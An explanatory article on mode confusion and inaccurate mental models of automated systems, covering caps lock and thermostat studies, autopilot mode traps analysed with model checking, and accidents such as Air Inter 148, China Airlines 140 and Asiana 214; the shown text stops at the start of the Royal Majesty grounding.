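# Mode confusion and inaccurate mental models of automated systems

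## What does it mean to misunderstand an automated system?

Mode confusion occurs when the operator of an automated system thinks it is in one mode when it is in another, or knows the mode but is wrong about what the system will do in it. An operator here is anyone who uses or supervises such a system, such as a pilot, a ship's officer, a driver, a clinician reading the output of a prediction program, or a person typing to a chatbot. Research on the problem began around 1980 with office machines, text editors and airliner cockpits, and has since spread to operating theatres and cars.

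Automation changes what operators have to know. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, observed that pilots and plant operators were turning from skilled handlers of controls into something closer to managers. A pilot flying by hand feels how the aircraft responds to each movement, while a pilot supervising an autopilot has to predict what it will do. The accuracy of that prediction is limited by the pilot's mental model of the autopilot.

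### Modes and mental models

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. A course text from Calvin University uses the simple example of the caps-lock key, which determines whether pressing the A key produces a capital or a small letter.

A typist who believes caps lock is off when it is on has mode confusion. If she then types her password, she makes a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. The computer's rejection of the password is an automation surprise, which is when a machine does something its operator did not expect. Mode confusion can also occur without an error or a surprise, as when she spends ten minutes typing only digits, which caps lock doesn't affect.

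A mental model is an operator's idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what the system will do next. The home thermostat is the standard example of a system people misunderstand. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their heating and found that they held two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting makes the heat flow faster. One well-educated informant compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. When people who hold the valve theory come home to a cold house, they turn the dial far past the temperature they want and turn it down again later. But the furnace in such a house runs at a constant rate, so the air reaches 68 °F no sooner with the dial at 85 than at 68.

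Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but he made clear that the evidence was thin. Of the 12 people in his focused interviews, two gave the full theory and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study he cites of 38 new houses, 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, 24% to 46% would turn the thermostat past the target temperature, depending on what the interviewers had just asked them about. None of these samples was national. A later British investigation, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found distinct and inaccurate models of how heating works, so the phenomenon is not limited to Michigan.

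### Three ways of being wrong

The typist and Bill are mistaken about a machine in different ways. Another kind of mistake doesn't involve reading a machine's state.

1. *Wrong about the current state.* The typist knows exactly what caps lock does. She doesn't know that it is on.
2. *Wrong about what that state does.* Bill can read his dial and has no doubt about where he set it. He is wrong about what the furnace does at that setting.
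3. *Wrong about which functions exist.* This runs in two directions. A man misses calls every night because his phone silences itself at ten o'clock, and he has never heard of the feature. His neighbour leaves a hot iron standing, sure that it will switch itself off, and the iron has no automatic cut-off.

The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. A bright lamp on the caps-lock key would solve the typist's problem, but a brighter thermostat display wouldn't help Bill, who already reads it correctly. Nor can an indicator on the iron show a function the iron doesn't have.

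*Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025), a review of how studies define drivers' mode awareness, reports a similar division between general knowledge of a system's modes and what they do (Type 1) and knowledge of which mode is active now (Type 2). Being wrong about the current state is a failure of Type 2. Type 1 combines knowledge of what a state does with knowledge of which functions exist. These are worth separating because a manual can correctly describe every mode it mentions and still omit a function, as the Boeing 737 MAX manuals did with the flight-control function MCAS.

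Researchers also differ in how broadly they use "mode confusion". Some of those cited by Plum and Shi apply it only to drivers who understand the modes but misjudge which one is active. The broader sense, which fits the cockpit research better, also includes errors about what the active mode does. The man with the iron has a wrong mental model but not mode confusion, because there are no modes involved.

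### From text editors to cockpits

Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed the idea of mode errors partly by watching people use a photocopier. The machine needed a plastic card, a budget number and a series of settings, and he and his colleagues listed what went wrong. In Norman's early definition, a person makes a mode error by believing the task is in mode I when it is actually in mode J. He noticed that people checked the copier's settings mostly when they wanted something unusual. For an ordinary copy, they assumed the machine was in its default state, but often it was not.

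Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 recorded slips, his own and other people's, and placed mode errors under "erroneous classification of the situation". The person correctly carries out the action he intended, but the action suits a different situation from the one he is in. In Norman's example, a writer using an experimental text editor types "edit", meaning to insert the word into a manuscript, but the editor is in command mode, where letters act as commands. The keystrokes delete the entire manuscript and then make the deletion impossible to undo.

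Earl Wiener of the University of Miami spent three years studying airline crews who flew the Boeing 757, then a new and highly automated aircraft. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft in general but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, crew errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener liked to say that pilots on such flight decks most often ask three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) repeats his list and adds a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode?

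These attitudes persisted. In autumn 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's survey statements to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different US airline. The statements, listed in UC San Diego's *Attitude Probe Codes*, include "I always know what mode the autopilot/flight director is in" and one saying that the automation still sometimes does things that surprise the pilot. The answers closely matched those from a decade before, even though the later group had more experience of the aircraft (a median of 2,570 hours against 1,100). However, only 562 of the 2,909 questionnaires came back usable. Such surveys also measure confidence rather than knowledge, since a pilot who is wrong about the mode without realizing it will agree that he always knows it.

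The flight mode annunciator, a strip of short text labels on a cockpit display, is meant to show the pilot which modes of the autopilot and the autothrottle (the automatic control of engine thrust) are active. It also shows which modes are armed, meaning set to take over once some condition occurs, such as the capture of a radio beam that leads to the runway. Hutchins and his colleagues added the statement "I always consult the flight mode annunciator" to the survey because conversations with pilots had made them doubt that pilots always did. Several respondents answered that they did not always consult it, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. The annunciator gives only the names of the modes, so even a pilot who checks it every time has to rely on his own mental model to predict what the aircraft will do.

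Sarter and Woods argued that Norman's concept was too narrow for machines like the autopilot. A word processor of the period did nothing until somebody typed, so a mistake about its mode had no effect until the user acted. An autopilot, once engaged, carries out long sequences by itself and can change mode without a direct command, so its supervisor can also err by failing to step in. The supervisor has to track and anticipate what the automation does, and Sarter and Woods proposed the term "mode awareness" for this ability.

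They also tested it. Twenty airline pilots flew a mission on a simulator that reproduced part of the cockpit, in a scenario full of events that would expose gaps in their understanding:

- During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, and so did not disconnect it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation completely correctly, and one of those four explained that he was trying to follow procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing.
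- When air traffic control told them to break off an automatic approach, most knew only one of the several ways to leave the mode, and fourteen "knew" at least one inappropriate way.
- About half did not know what the flight management system would do after losing the signal that guides the descent to the runway.
- Several entered a new flight-path target without activating any mode to pursue it, and were surprised that the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, for whom hearing the new target would have been enough.

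The pilots in the first item were wrong about the current state, and those in the last were wrong about what a state does, but the distinction isn't always clear. Some pilots could describe the takeoff settings accurately in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. They deliberately filled the scenario with problems, so the percentages reflect what pilots did not grasp under pressure and don't measure how often ordinary flights go wrong.

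They used this and their earlier work to trace the problem to "buggy mental models" and opaque indications of what the automation is doing. The US Federal Aviation Administration later spent two years reviewing modern flight decks and concluded, as Learmount reported in the aviation press, that flight management systems often surprise pilots and sometimes leave them dangerously confused. The agency offered no single solution.

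### Why a wrong model lasts

Experience may not correct a false theory, because a false theory can predict quite well. Kempton examined how the valve theory would lead people to heat their homes and found much of it sound. The theory implies that higher settings burn more fuel, which is true, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat. It implies turning the dial up in cold weather, which is sensible in the many houses where some rooms cool down. It also implies turning the dial up high on coming home, and a person with cold clothes and cold walls around him does feel comfortable sooner if the air briefly overshoots the temperature he wants. By contrast, a simple feedback theory led one informant's husband to argue, wrongly, that turning the heat down at night saves nothing.

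People tend to explain away evidence against the theory. Bill had heard his parents' furnace switch itself on and off during the night, which a tap doesn't do, and decided that their thermostat must be a more sophisticated kind. Seven months later, he told Kempton that the interview had briefly forced the feedback theory on him, but that he had then forgotten it and probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

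The same thing happened with far more at stake at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the panel indicator showed it closed because it monitored the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. A high temperature in the drain line suggested the valve was open, but the operators already knew of a slight leak there, which would also explain the heat. Norman blamed the system rather than the operators because the evidence in front of them fitted a different state from the one the plant was in.

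Complexity makes this worse, because no pilot can fully understand an autopilot. Hutchins and colleagues note that the diagrams of an airliner's autoflight logic run to dozens of pages, and that the full detail is probably too much even for the engineers who created it. So pilots use simplified models, and Hutchins and colleagues think they should. But much of the complexity comes from rare conditions, which simplified models naturally leave out. Sarter and Woods point out that well-engineered automation works well in routine situations, and that any one operator rarely encounters the complications that expose a misunderstanding. Years of uneventful flights may therefore confirm the accurate parts of a pilot's model without testing the rest.

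An autopilot's logic is written down, so a user's mental model can be a simplified version of it. A learned component has no such written logic to simplify, because its developers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Examples include the language model behind a chatbot and a hospital program trained on past records to predict which patients will deteriorate.

### Over-trust and inattention

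An operator can have a correct mental model and still behave badly. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver using Level 2 assistance, in which the car both steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise at all times. The driver picks up the phone and answers a text from their spouse. A passenger could not tell whether the driver thinks the car is in a mode that needs no supervision, which is mode confusion, or knows that it needs supervision but puts the spouse first, which the literature calls misuse.

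A driver who over-trusts a car knows which mode is active and what it does, but overestimates how reliably the car will do it. An inattentive driver may understand all of this correctly but is looking elsewhere. Both over-trust and inattention can lead to mode confusion, since a person who stops watching will miss a change of mode, but both can also occur without it. Writers on aviation often group the two under "complacency". An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) quotes a definition of complacent pilots as overconfident in the automation and insufficiently vigilant, and concludes that complacency occurs when the supervisor is unaware of what the machine is doing or about to do. That is true of some complacent operators, but not of a driver who knows which mode is active and texts anyway.

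Conversely, a confused operator may do the right thing by luck, because the interface prompted him, or, like the pilot in the aborted takeoff, because he was following a procedure. Behavior alone is therefore weak evidence of what a person believes. Kempton had hourly records from a New Jersey house where somebody changed the thermostat setting almost constantly, as a believer in the valve theory would, but he had not interviewed the occupants and conceded that they might simply have disagreed about the temperature. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator settings of 47 flats in a British care home for 12 months. In about a quarter of the flats, the residents hardly touched the controls, which fits any theory of heating or none. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures. Sarter and Woods had done so in their simulator, where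 they watched what the pilots did and then asked them what they thought the automation had been doing.

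## How does a machine change mode without its operator's knowledge?

Some machines can change mode without a direct command from the operator. Researchers call this an indirect mode change. An autopilot, for example, changes mode on the pilot's command, but also when the aircraft reaches a certain height, when a radio signal arrives or fails, or when the pilot adjusts a setting that seems unrelated to modes. Caps lock, by contrast, changes only when somebody presses the key, so a typist who kept track of her presses would always know its state.

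Engineers describe this behaviour with a state machine: a list of states, a list of events, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of the two. Caps lock has two states, on and off, and one event, a key press, which switches it from one state to the other. An autopilot has many more states, and many of its events come from the aircraft rather than the pilot. The same pilot action can therefore have different results, depending on how the last event from the aircraft changed the autopilot's state.

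Indirect mode changes have several common causes:

- The machine reaches a target. An autopilot climbing to 5,000 feet switches to holding altitude when it gets there.
- An armed mode becomes active, as when a landing mode takes over at the runway's radio beam.
- The aircraft crosses a protection limit. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, mention protective functions that take control from the pilot and that the pilot cannot override.
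- One setting alters another. In the airliner autopilot they studied, turning the altitude knob at the wrong moment switches the autopilot out of the mode that levels the aircraft off.
- A sensor or signal fails, as in the lost descent signal of Sarter and Woods's scenario.

Most indirect mode changes are harmless, and pilots want them. A pilot who sets a climb to 5,000 feet wants the aircraft to level off there automatically. An indirect change becomes a problem when the new mode alters what a familiar control does.

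### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The researchers observed five altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA described one of them in a 1995 paper, and Rushby (2002) retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

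The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD (vertical speed) mode, it climbs at a rate the pilot sets. In IAS (indicated airspeed) mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. In ALT HLD (altitude hold) mode, it stays level. The pilot can also arm an altitude capture, which limits the climb to a chosen altitude. Without an armed capture, a climb in VERT SPD or IAS continues indefinitely. Near the chosen altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, to level off smoothly. When it enters ALT CAP, it disarms the capture because the aircraft is already levelling off.

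The events ran as follows:

1. The crew had abandoned a landing and were level at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000.
2. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed the capture. He selected VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute and set the autothrottle to hold 256 knots.
3. He called for the flaps to come up at 3,500 feet and for the slats, the movable panels on the front of the wing, at 4,000.
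4. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. The pitch mode changed to IAS, and the capture stayed armed.
5. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched itself to ALT CAP and disarmed the capture. On the flight mode annunciator, ALT CAP appeared as the pitch mode and the window for armed modes went blank.
6. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into VERT SPD, with no capture armed.
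7. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a voice warning sounding.

The captain's diagnosis was wrong, because the capture had armed at 2,100 feet. If he had turned the wheel a fifth of a second earlier, he would have changed only the rate of climb, and the autopilot would still have levelled off at 5,000 feet. Because he turned it when he did, the autopilot did not level off, which pilots call "killing the capture".

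Closer attention would hardly have helped him, since nobody can read a new label and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second. According to a lecture slide titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot wanted a less abrupt level-off and had looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the annunciator before he reached for the wheel. The mode changed while he was reaching. But the trap stays open for the rest of the levelling-off, so a pilot who turned the wheel several seconds later would also kill the capture. He would have had time to read the annunciator, though the only sign that the capture was no longer armed would have been a blank window where ALT used to be. (Whether pilots notice such changes is a separate question, which eye-tracking studies address.)

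The moment of the change is also hard to predict. According to Degani, Heymann and colleagues, the autopilot they studied essentially begins the capture when the height still to climb equals v²/2a, where v is the vertical speed and a is the vertical acceleration used for levelling off. This is the distance the aircraft needs to stop climbing. Because v is squared, an aircraft climbing twice as fast begins its capture four times as far below the target. A pilot used to gentle climbs may be surprised at how early the mode changes in a steep one.

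### Running the pilot's model against the machine

Palmer found the fault by watching crews in a simulator. This method is expensive and covers only the situations that happen to arise. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, proposed searching for such faults by comparing two state machines, one describing the autopilot and the other the pilot's mental model. They run both on the same events and look for a point where the two differ.

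The pilot believes that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it. These plausible beliefs form a model with three states: holding altitude, climbing with a capture active, and climbing without one. The autopilot has four, because the pilot's "capture active" state covers two of them: the capture is armed and waiting, or the autopilot is in ALT CAP and levelling off.

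A pilot's model can have fewer states than the autopilot and still be correct. A pilot may know all about ALT CAP and treat it as an internal detail of how the capture works. That would be a good simplification if every control did the same thing in both of the states he has merged. To check whether they do, the analyst matches both of the autopilot's capture states to "capture active" in the pilot's model, starts both machines in matching states, and tries every sequence of events. With four states in one machine and three in the other, there are at most 12 pairs of states to examine. The table shows the sequence that exposes the fault.

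| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Holding altitude | Holding altitude | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | Capture not armed | Capture not active | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Capture armed | Capture active | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | Capture active | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | Capture not armed | Capture active | **No** |

The pilot takes the same action in the second and last rows. In the pilot's model, this action never affects an active capture, but in the autopilot it cancels the capture, though only after the aircraft has come near the target altitude.

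For larger systems, a computer has to do the searching, using a technique called model checking that engineers already used routinely on hardware designs with many millions of states. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote the MD-88 example for Murphi, a search program from Stanford University. His specification tracks the pitch mode, whether the capture is armed, and whether the pilot thinks a capture is active. It also requires that in every reachable state, the pilot thinks a capture is active exactly when one is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP. Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The sequence was the same as in the simulator: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot selects VERT SPD.

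Rushby's specification leaves out nearly everything else about flying. It has no altitudes or speeds, only events for nearing and reaching the target, and it allows these events to occur in physically impossible orders. For this kind of fault, these simplifications can produce false alarms but cannot hide a real problem, because the simplified autopilot can do everything the detailed one can and more. But the specification must still describe the real MD-88 autopilot, and Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his did. His result shows that the method can find a known fault in a description that contains it.

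### Testing the repair

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already modelled the relevant part of the autopilot's software and found the problem by examining the model by hand. Their proposed repair, in Rushby's terms, was to keep the capture armed through ALT CAP until the autopilot entered ALT HLD. A pilot who turned the vertical speed wheel during the levelling-off would then change the climb rate but keep the altitude limit.

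Rushby made the changes in his specification, ran the search again, and found a new disagreement. If the pilot armed a capture and then pressed the altitude hold button, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, but it stayed armed in the pilot's model. Leveson and Palmer's specification had the same problem, which they had not reported after examining it by hand. Rushby decided that altitude hold should only suspend the capture, and undid that part of the repair.

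The next search found another disagreement. Suppose the pilot arms the capture, the autopilot enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. This disarms the capture, but the aircraft stays in ALT CAP and keeps levelling off. Rushby saw no obviously best fix, so he made the button do nothing during ALT CAP. The program then explored all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

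This last change made the two machines agree partly by changing the model of the pilot. In Rushby's specification, the press affects neither the autopilot nor the pilot's beliefs. A real pilot would have to know that the button does nothing during ALT CAP, the mode that the original mental model left out. Leveson and Palmer had also warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals, and that the autopilot might need an extra safeguard against switching rapidly back and forth between pitch modes. Rushby's searches did not cover either problem.

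He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly reverses the pilot's belief about the capture. This produced many disagreements. He then added a light showing whether the capture was armed and had the pilot look at it before every action. After these changes, no action by the pilot ended in a disagreement, but the remedy works only if the pilot looks each time.

### When is an interface good enough?

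Rushby's method tests whether the pilot's beliefs match the machine. Asaf Degani, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, of the Technion in Israel, asked whether the pilot has enough information to do a particular job. They worked from extensive simulator flights with an unnamed airliner autopilot, and *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* gives a simple example of its behaviour.

An aircraft is climbing from 5,000 feet to 9,000. At 7,000, the autopilot enters its capture mode and begins to level off. At 8,500, air traffic control tells the crew to go back down, and the pilot dials in a new altitude. If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there, but if it is 6,000, the aircraft keeps climbing with no limit. This happens because the autopilot accepts a new altitude above the point where the capture began (7,000 feet here) but abandons the capture for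 one below it.

A crew reported such an incident to NASA's confidential reporting system. They were climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when they received clearance to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. The aircraft was at 28,500 feet when the controller asked the crew for their altitude.

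Degani, Heymann and colleagues set two conditions that a user's model and display must meet together. First, whenever the machine can make a transition, the user's model must contain a corresponding one; otherwise the model is incorrect. Second, a user who follows the machine through the model and the display must never face two possible outcomes that differ in a way that matters for his task; otherwise the model is too coarse. The task here was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the altitude in the window.

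The researchers took the user's model from the manufacturer's training manual. A pilot who learned from it would expect any new altitude below the aircraft's current one to cancel the capture during a climb, but in the example, setting 8,000 feet does not cancel it. When the researchers combined the manual's model with the real machine, the second condition failed in two places, when the pilot set a new altitude during capture and when the pilot moved the vertical speed wheel while the aircraft was holding altitude.

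Correcting the manual would not solve the problem. A pilot who knew the true rule would also need to know the altitude at which the capture began, and the cockpit doesn't display it. He would have to notice the automatic change as it happened and read the altimeter at that instant. Degani and Heymann conclude that more training is not enough here and that the designers have to change either the display or the autopilot. The display could show the altitude at which the capture began or whether the aircraft will level off. The second would be easier for the pilot because he wouldn't have to compare altitudes.

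A good display doesn't have to show everything. Degani, Heymann and colleagues describe a toy machine with three safe states and one forbidden state. The user must avoid any button press that leads to the forbidden state, and can do so without telling two of the safe states apart. The researchers propose a procedure for finding the least detailed display that is still unambiguous for the task.

### Whose mental model?

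All of these comparisons need a mental model as an input, but nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, and pilots differ a great deal. For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of automation surprises and asked what had caused them. In one, which was almost the same as the incident above, the autopilot has begun a capture, the pilot dials in an altitude below the aircraft, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. Of the 89 pilots who received this question, 49.4% gave only acceptable explanations, 41.6% gave no acceptable explanations, and the rest gave a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable ones. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation explained who did well.

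Even an acceptable answer may be an incomplete model. Mauro and colleagues' own explanation is that the autopilot has entered its capture mode and is no longer responding to new inputs. A pilot who believed this of Degani and Heymann's autopilot would correctly predict that the aircraft won't go to 6,000 feet, but would be surprised when it went to 8,000.

Rushby and colleagues reply that the aim is to judge a design, and that one pilot's model would reveal little about it. They prefer a generic model taken from the training material, since one purpose of a manual is to give pilots an adequate model. This is a good answer when the test finds a fault, as in Degani and Heymann's case. If a pilot who had learned the manual perfectly would still be surprised, the manual or the machine needs to change, however much real pilots vary.

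The reply is weaker when the test finds nothing, because many pilots will have forgotten or simplified what they learned. Rushby suggests a partial solution. Denis Javaux and Peter Polson proposed that people simplify their models in predictable ways, by dropping the parts they rarely use, so an analyst could apply the same simplifications to the manual's model and test the result. Manuals are also incomplete. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that pilot training material for the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 documented fewer than half of the rules researchers were studying. A formal comparison can expose such a gap, but it can't show what pilots have guessed to fill it.

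The objection applies more strongly to the MD-88 analysis than to Degani and Heymann's. Rushby based the mental model on his own judgement of what a pilot might plausibly think, and he already knew which surprise he was looking for. The captain's remark does fit the model, since he suspected the arming rather than his own turn of the wheel.

Nancy Leveson, then at the University of Washington, took an approach that needs no mental model at all. She and her colleagues drew up a list of design features that tend to cause mode errors, so that an analyst can check a design for each of them. The list began with six categories, which the two autopilots above illustrate well:

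- Ambiguous interfaces. Degani and Heymann's autopilot shows the same "vertical speed" label whether or not the climb has a limit.
- Inconsistent behaviour. On that autopilot, a new altitude is certain to be captured in one climb mode but not after the automatic change to capture mode.
- Indirect mode changes, such as the MD-88's switch to ALT CAP.
- Lack of appropriate feedback. No display shows where the capture began.
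- Limits on the operator's authority, as with protective functions that a pilot can't override.
- Unintended side effects. The MD-88 captain meant to adjust his climb rate and also removed its limit.

By the time Rushby wrote, the list had grown to about 15 features. Its drawback is that it identifies possible faults rather than proven ones. Every autopilot that levels off by itself makes an indirect mode change, and someone still has to work out which of those changes will surprise a pilot. Rushby therefore regards the list and the automated search as complementary. He notes that his own method can't detect problems that arise when a pilot has the right model but fails to recall it or has too much else to attend to.

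It is less clear how well these methods predict unknown faults. Campos and Harrison (2001) pointed out that Leveson and Palmer's analysis and Rushby's were both retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. The two extra surprises in the repaired MD-88 design are these studies' best evidence of prediction, but they came from a specification with a handful of states. Later researchers tried to bring the analysis into the design process. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined exhaustive search with simulations of pilot and aircraft over time to find potential surprises early in design. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), including Leveson, adapted a broader method of hazard analysis that covers organisations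 and safety culture as well as software and operators.

The comparison of two state machines also needs written rules for the machine, which learned components lack.

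## Which accidents have been traced to mode confusion?

Comparing how a machine works with how its manual describes it can show that the machine could mislead a well-trained pilot. To determine whether this has led to accidents, investigators have to use recordings, wreckage and testimony to infer what people believed. The evidence is much better for some accidents than for others.

### Air Inter 148: an angle or a rate

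On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg at night and in cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The aircraft had descended at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) calls this the pivotal event, and the French commission of investigation built its analysis around it.

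The A320's autopilot let the pilot set a steady descent either as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed (VS) mode, or as an angle below the horizontal, in flight path angle (FPA) mode. He set both values with the same knob and switched between the modes with a button. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If he dialled in those digits while the autopilot was in VS mode, the window showed 33, which meant 3,300 feet per minute.

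An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so the correct rate is roughly 850 feet per minute. Entering the same digits in the wrong mode produces a descent almost four times as fast.

The button also changed how the autopilot steered. It paired VS with heading mode, and FPA with track mode, which follows a path over the ground. Air Inter's procedure required the crew to select track and FPA before the turn towards the runway. But the controller was giving the crew headings to fly, and the commission thought the captain might have delayed the change because heading mode made those instructions easier to follow. That delay would have left the autopilot in VS, the wrong mode for the descent.

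The cockpit displays showed what was happening. A small display above the button showed which pair of modes was active. On the main flight display, the vertical speed needle reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet per minute and turned amber. The captain noticed that the aircraft was gaining speed and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. Sixteen seconds before the impact he remarked, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", but the co-pilot was talking about their alignment with the runway, and the conversation stayed on that subject. The aircraft crashed less than a minute after the descent began.

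Nobody knows for certain that the crew had the mode wrong. The A320's recorders did not store the values that pilots selected or all of the autopilot's modes, so the commission had to infer from the flight path that VS was "almost certainly" active. It then drew up a tree of every possible cause of the rapid descent and eliminated what the evidence ruled out. It kept three explanations:

- The crew believed that FPA was active. They had forgotten to change modes, or had pressed a similar button that switches the altitude display between feet and metres. The commission judged this "quite probable".
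- The captain knew that VS was active but dialled in the number he remembered from his briefing without thinking about the units. The commission judged this "quite probable" too.
- The control panel was faulty. Either the mode button did not work, or the panel sent the autopilot a different value from the one the captain had set. The commission judged this "not very probable".

Writers on automation often treat the Strasbourg accident as a classic example of mode confusion, but the commission did not rank that explanation above the second, in which the captain was right about the mode but wrong about the number. If the button had failed, the crew would also have been mistaken about the mode, but not through any error of their own.

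The best evidence for a human error is that the selected value had the same digits as the briefed angle. The commission considered whether the captain might have spun the knob quickly, meaning to refine the value later, and then forgotten. It thought this unlikely, partly because a careless spin would have had to land on exactly those digits. The match is also evidence against a corrupted value, but not against a button that failed to work.

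The commission concluded, in a passage reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, that the layout of the cockpit's vertical mode controls could have contributed to the accident. But it acknowledged that it could not demonstrate a direct link between the layout and this crew's error.

### China Airlines 140: the right mode, misunderstood

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 stalled and crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, and 264 of the 271 people on board died. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing and climb away. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active and tried to continue the landing.

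The first officer pushed the control column forward to lower the nose. The autopilot, which was set to climb, responded by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to raise the nose. Pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot in this mode. By the time the crew disconnected it, the stabilizer was near its nose-up limit. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled.

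The captain knew that the first officer had triggered the go lever and was in go-around mode, and he says so on the cockpit recording. The mode label was correct, but it didn't show the pilots that pushing against the autopilot was making the problem worse. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that neither pilot sufficiently understood what happened when a pilot did this, and noted that no warning alerted them directly to the position of the stabilizer.

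### Asiana 214: a throttle that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too slowly and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the aircraft's mode changes in *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* (2014).

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change speed, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. He then lowered the nose. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the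 change to HOLD.

Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust thrust temporarily. HOLD makes this unnecessary because the autothrottle stops controlling thrust when the pilot moves the levers. The pilot at San Francisco had moved them to stop an unwanted climb, and he needed the autothrottle to resume control as the aircraft slowed.

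According to the Boston broadcaster GBH (2014), the airline admitted that the crew had failed to monitor and maintain airspeed. But it argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. This is evidence of a wrong mental model, though the airline had an interest in blaming the design.

The NTSB was able to reach a firmer conclusion about this accident than the French commission had about Strasbourg, but mode confusion is only part of it. AIN's *Asiana 214* lists four elements in the probable cause: the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and a late decision to abandon the landing. Monitoring the airspeed could have saved the aircraft even if the crew had known nothing about HOLD. The NTSB also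 named the system's complexity as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

### Royal Majesty: a day and a half of dead reckoning

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. A little over 34 hours later it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt.

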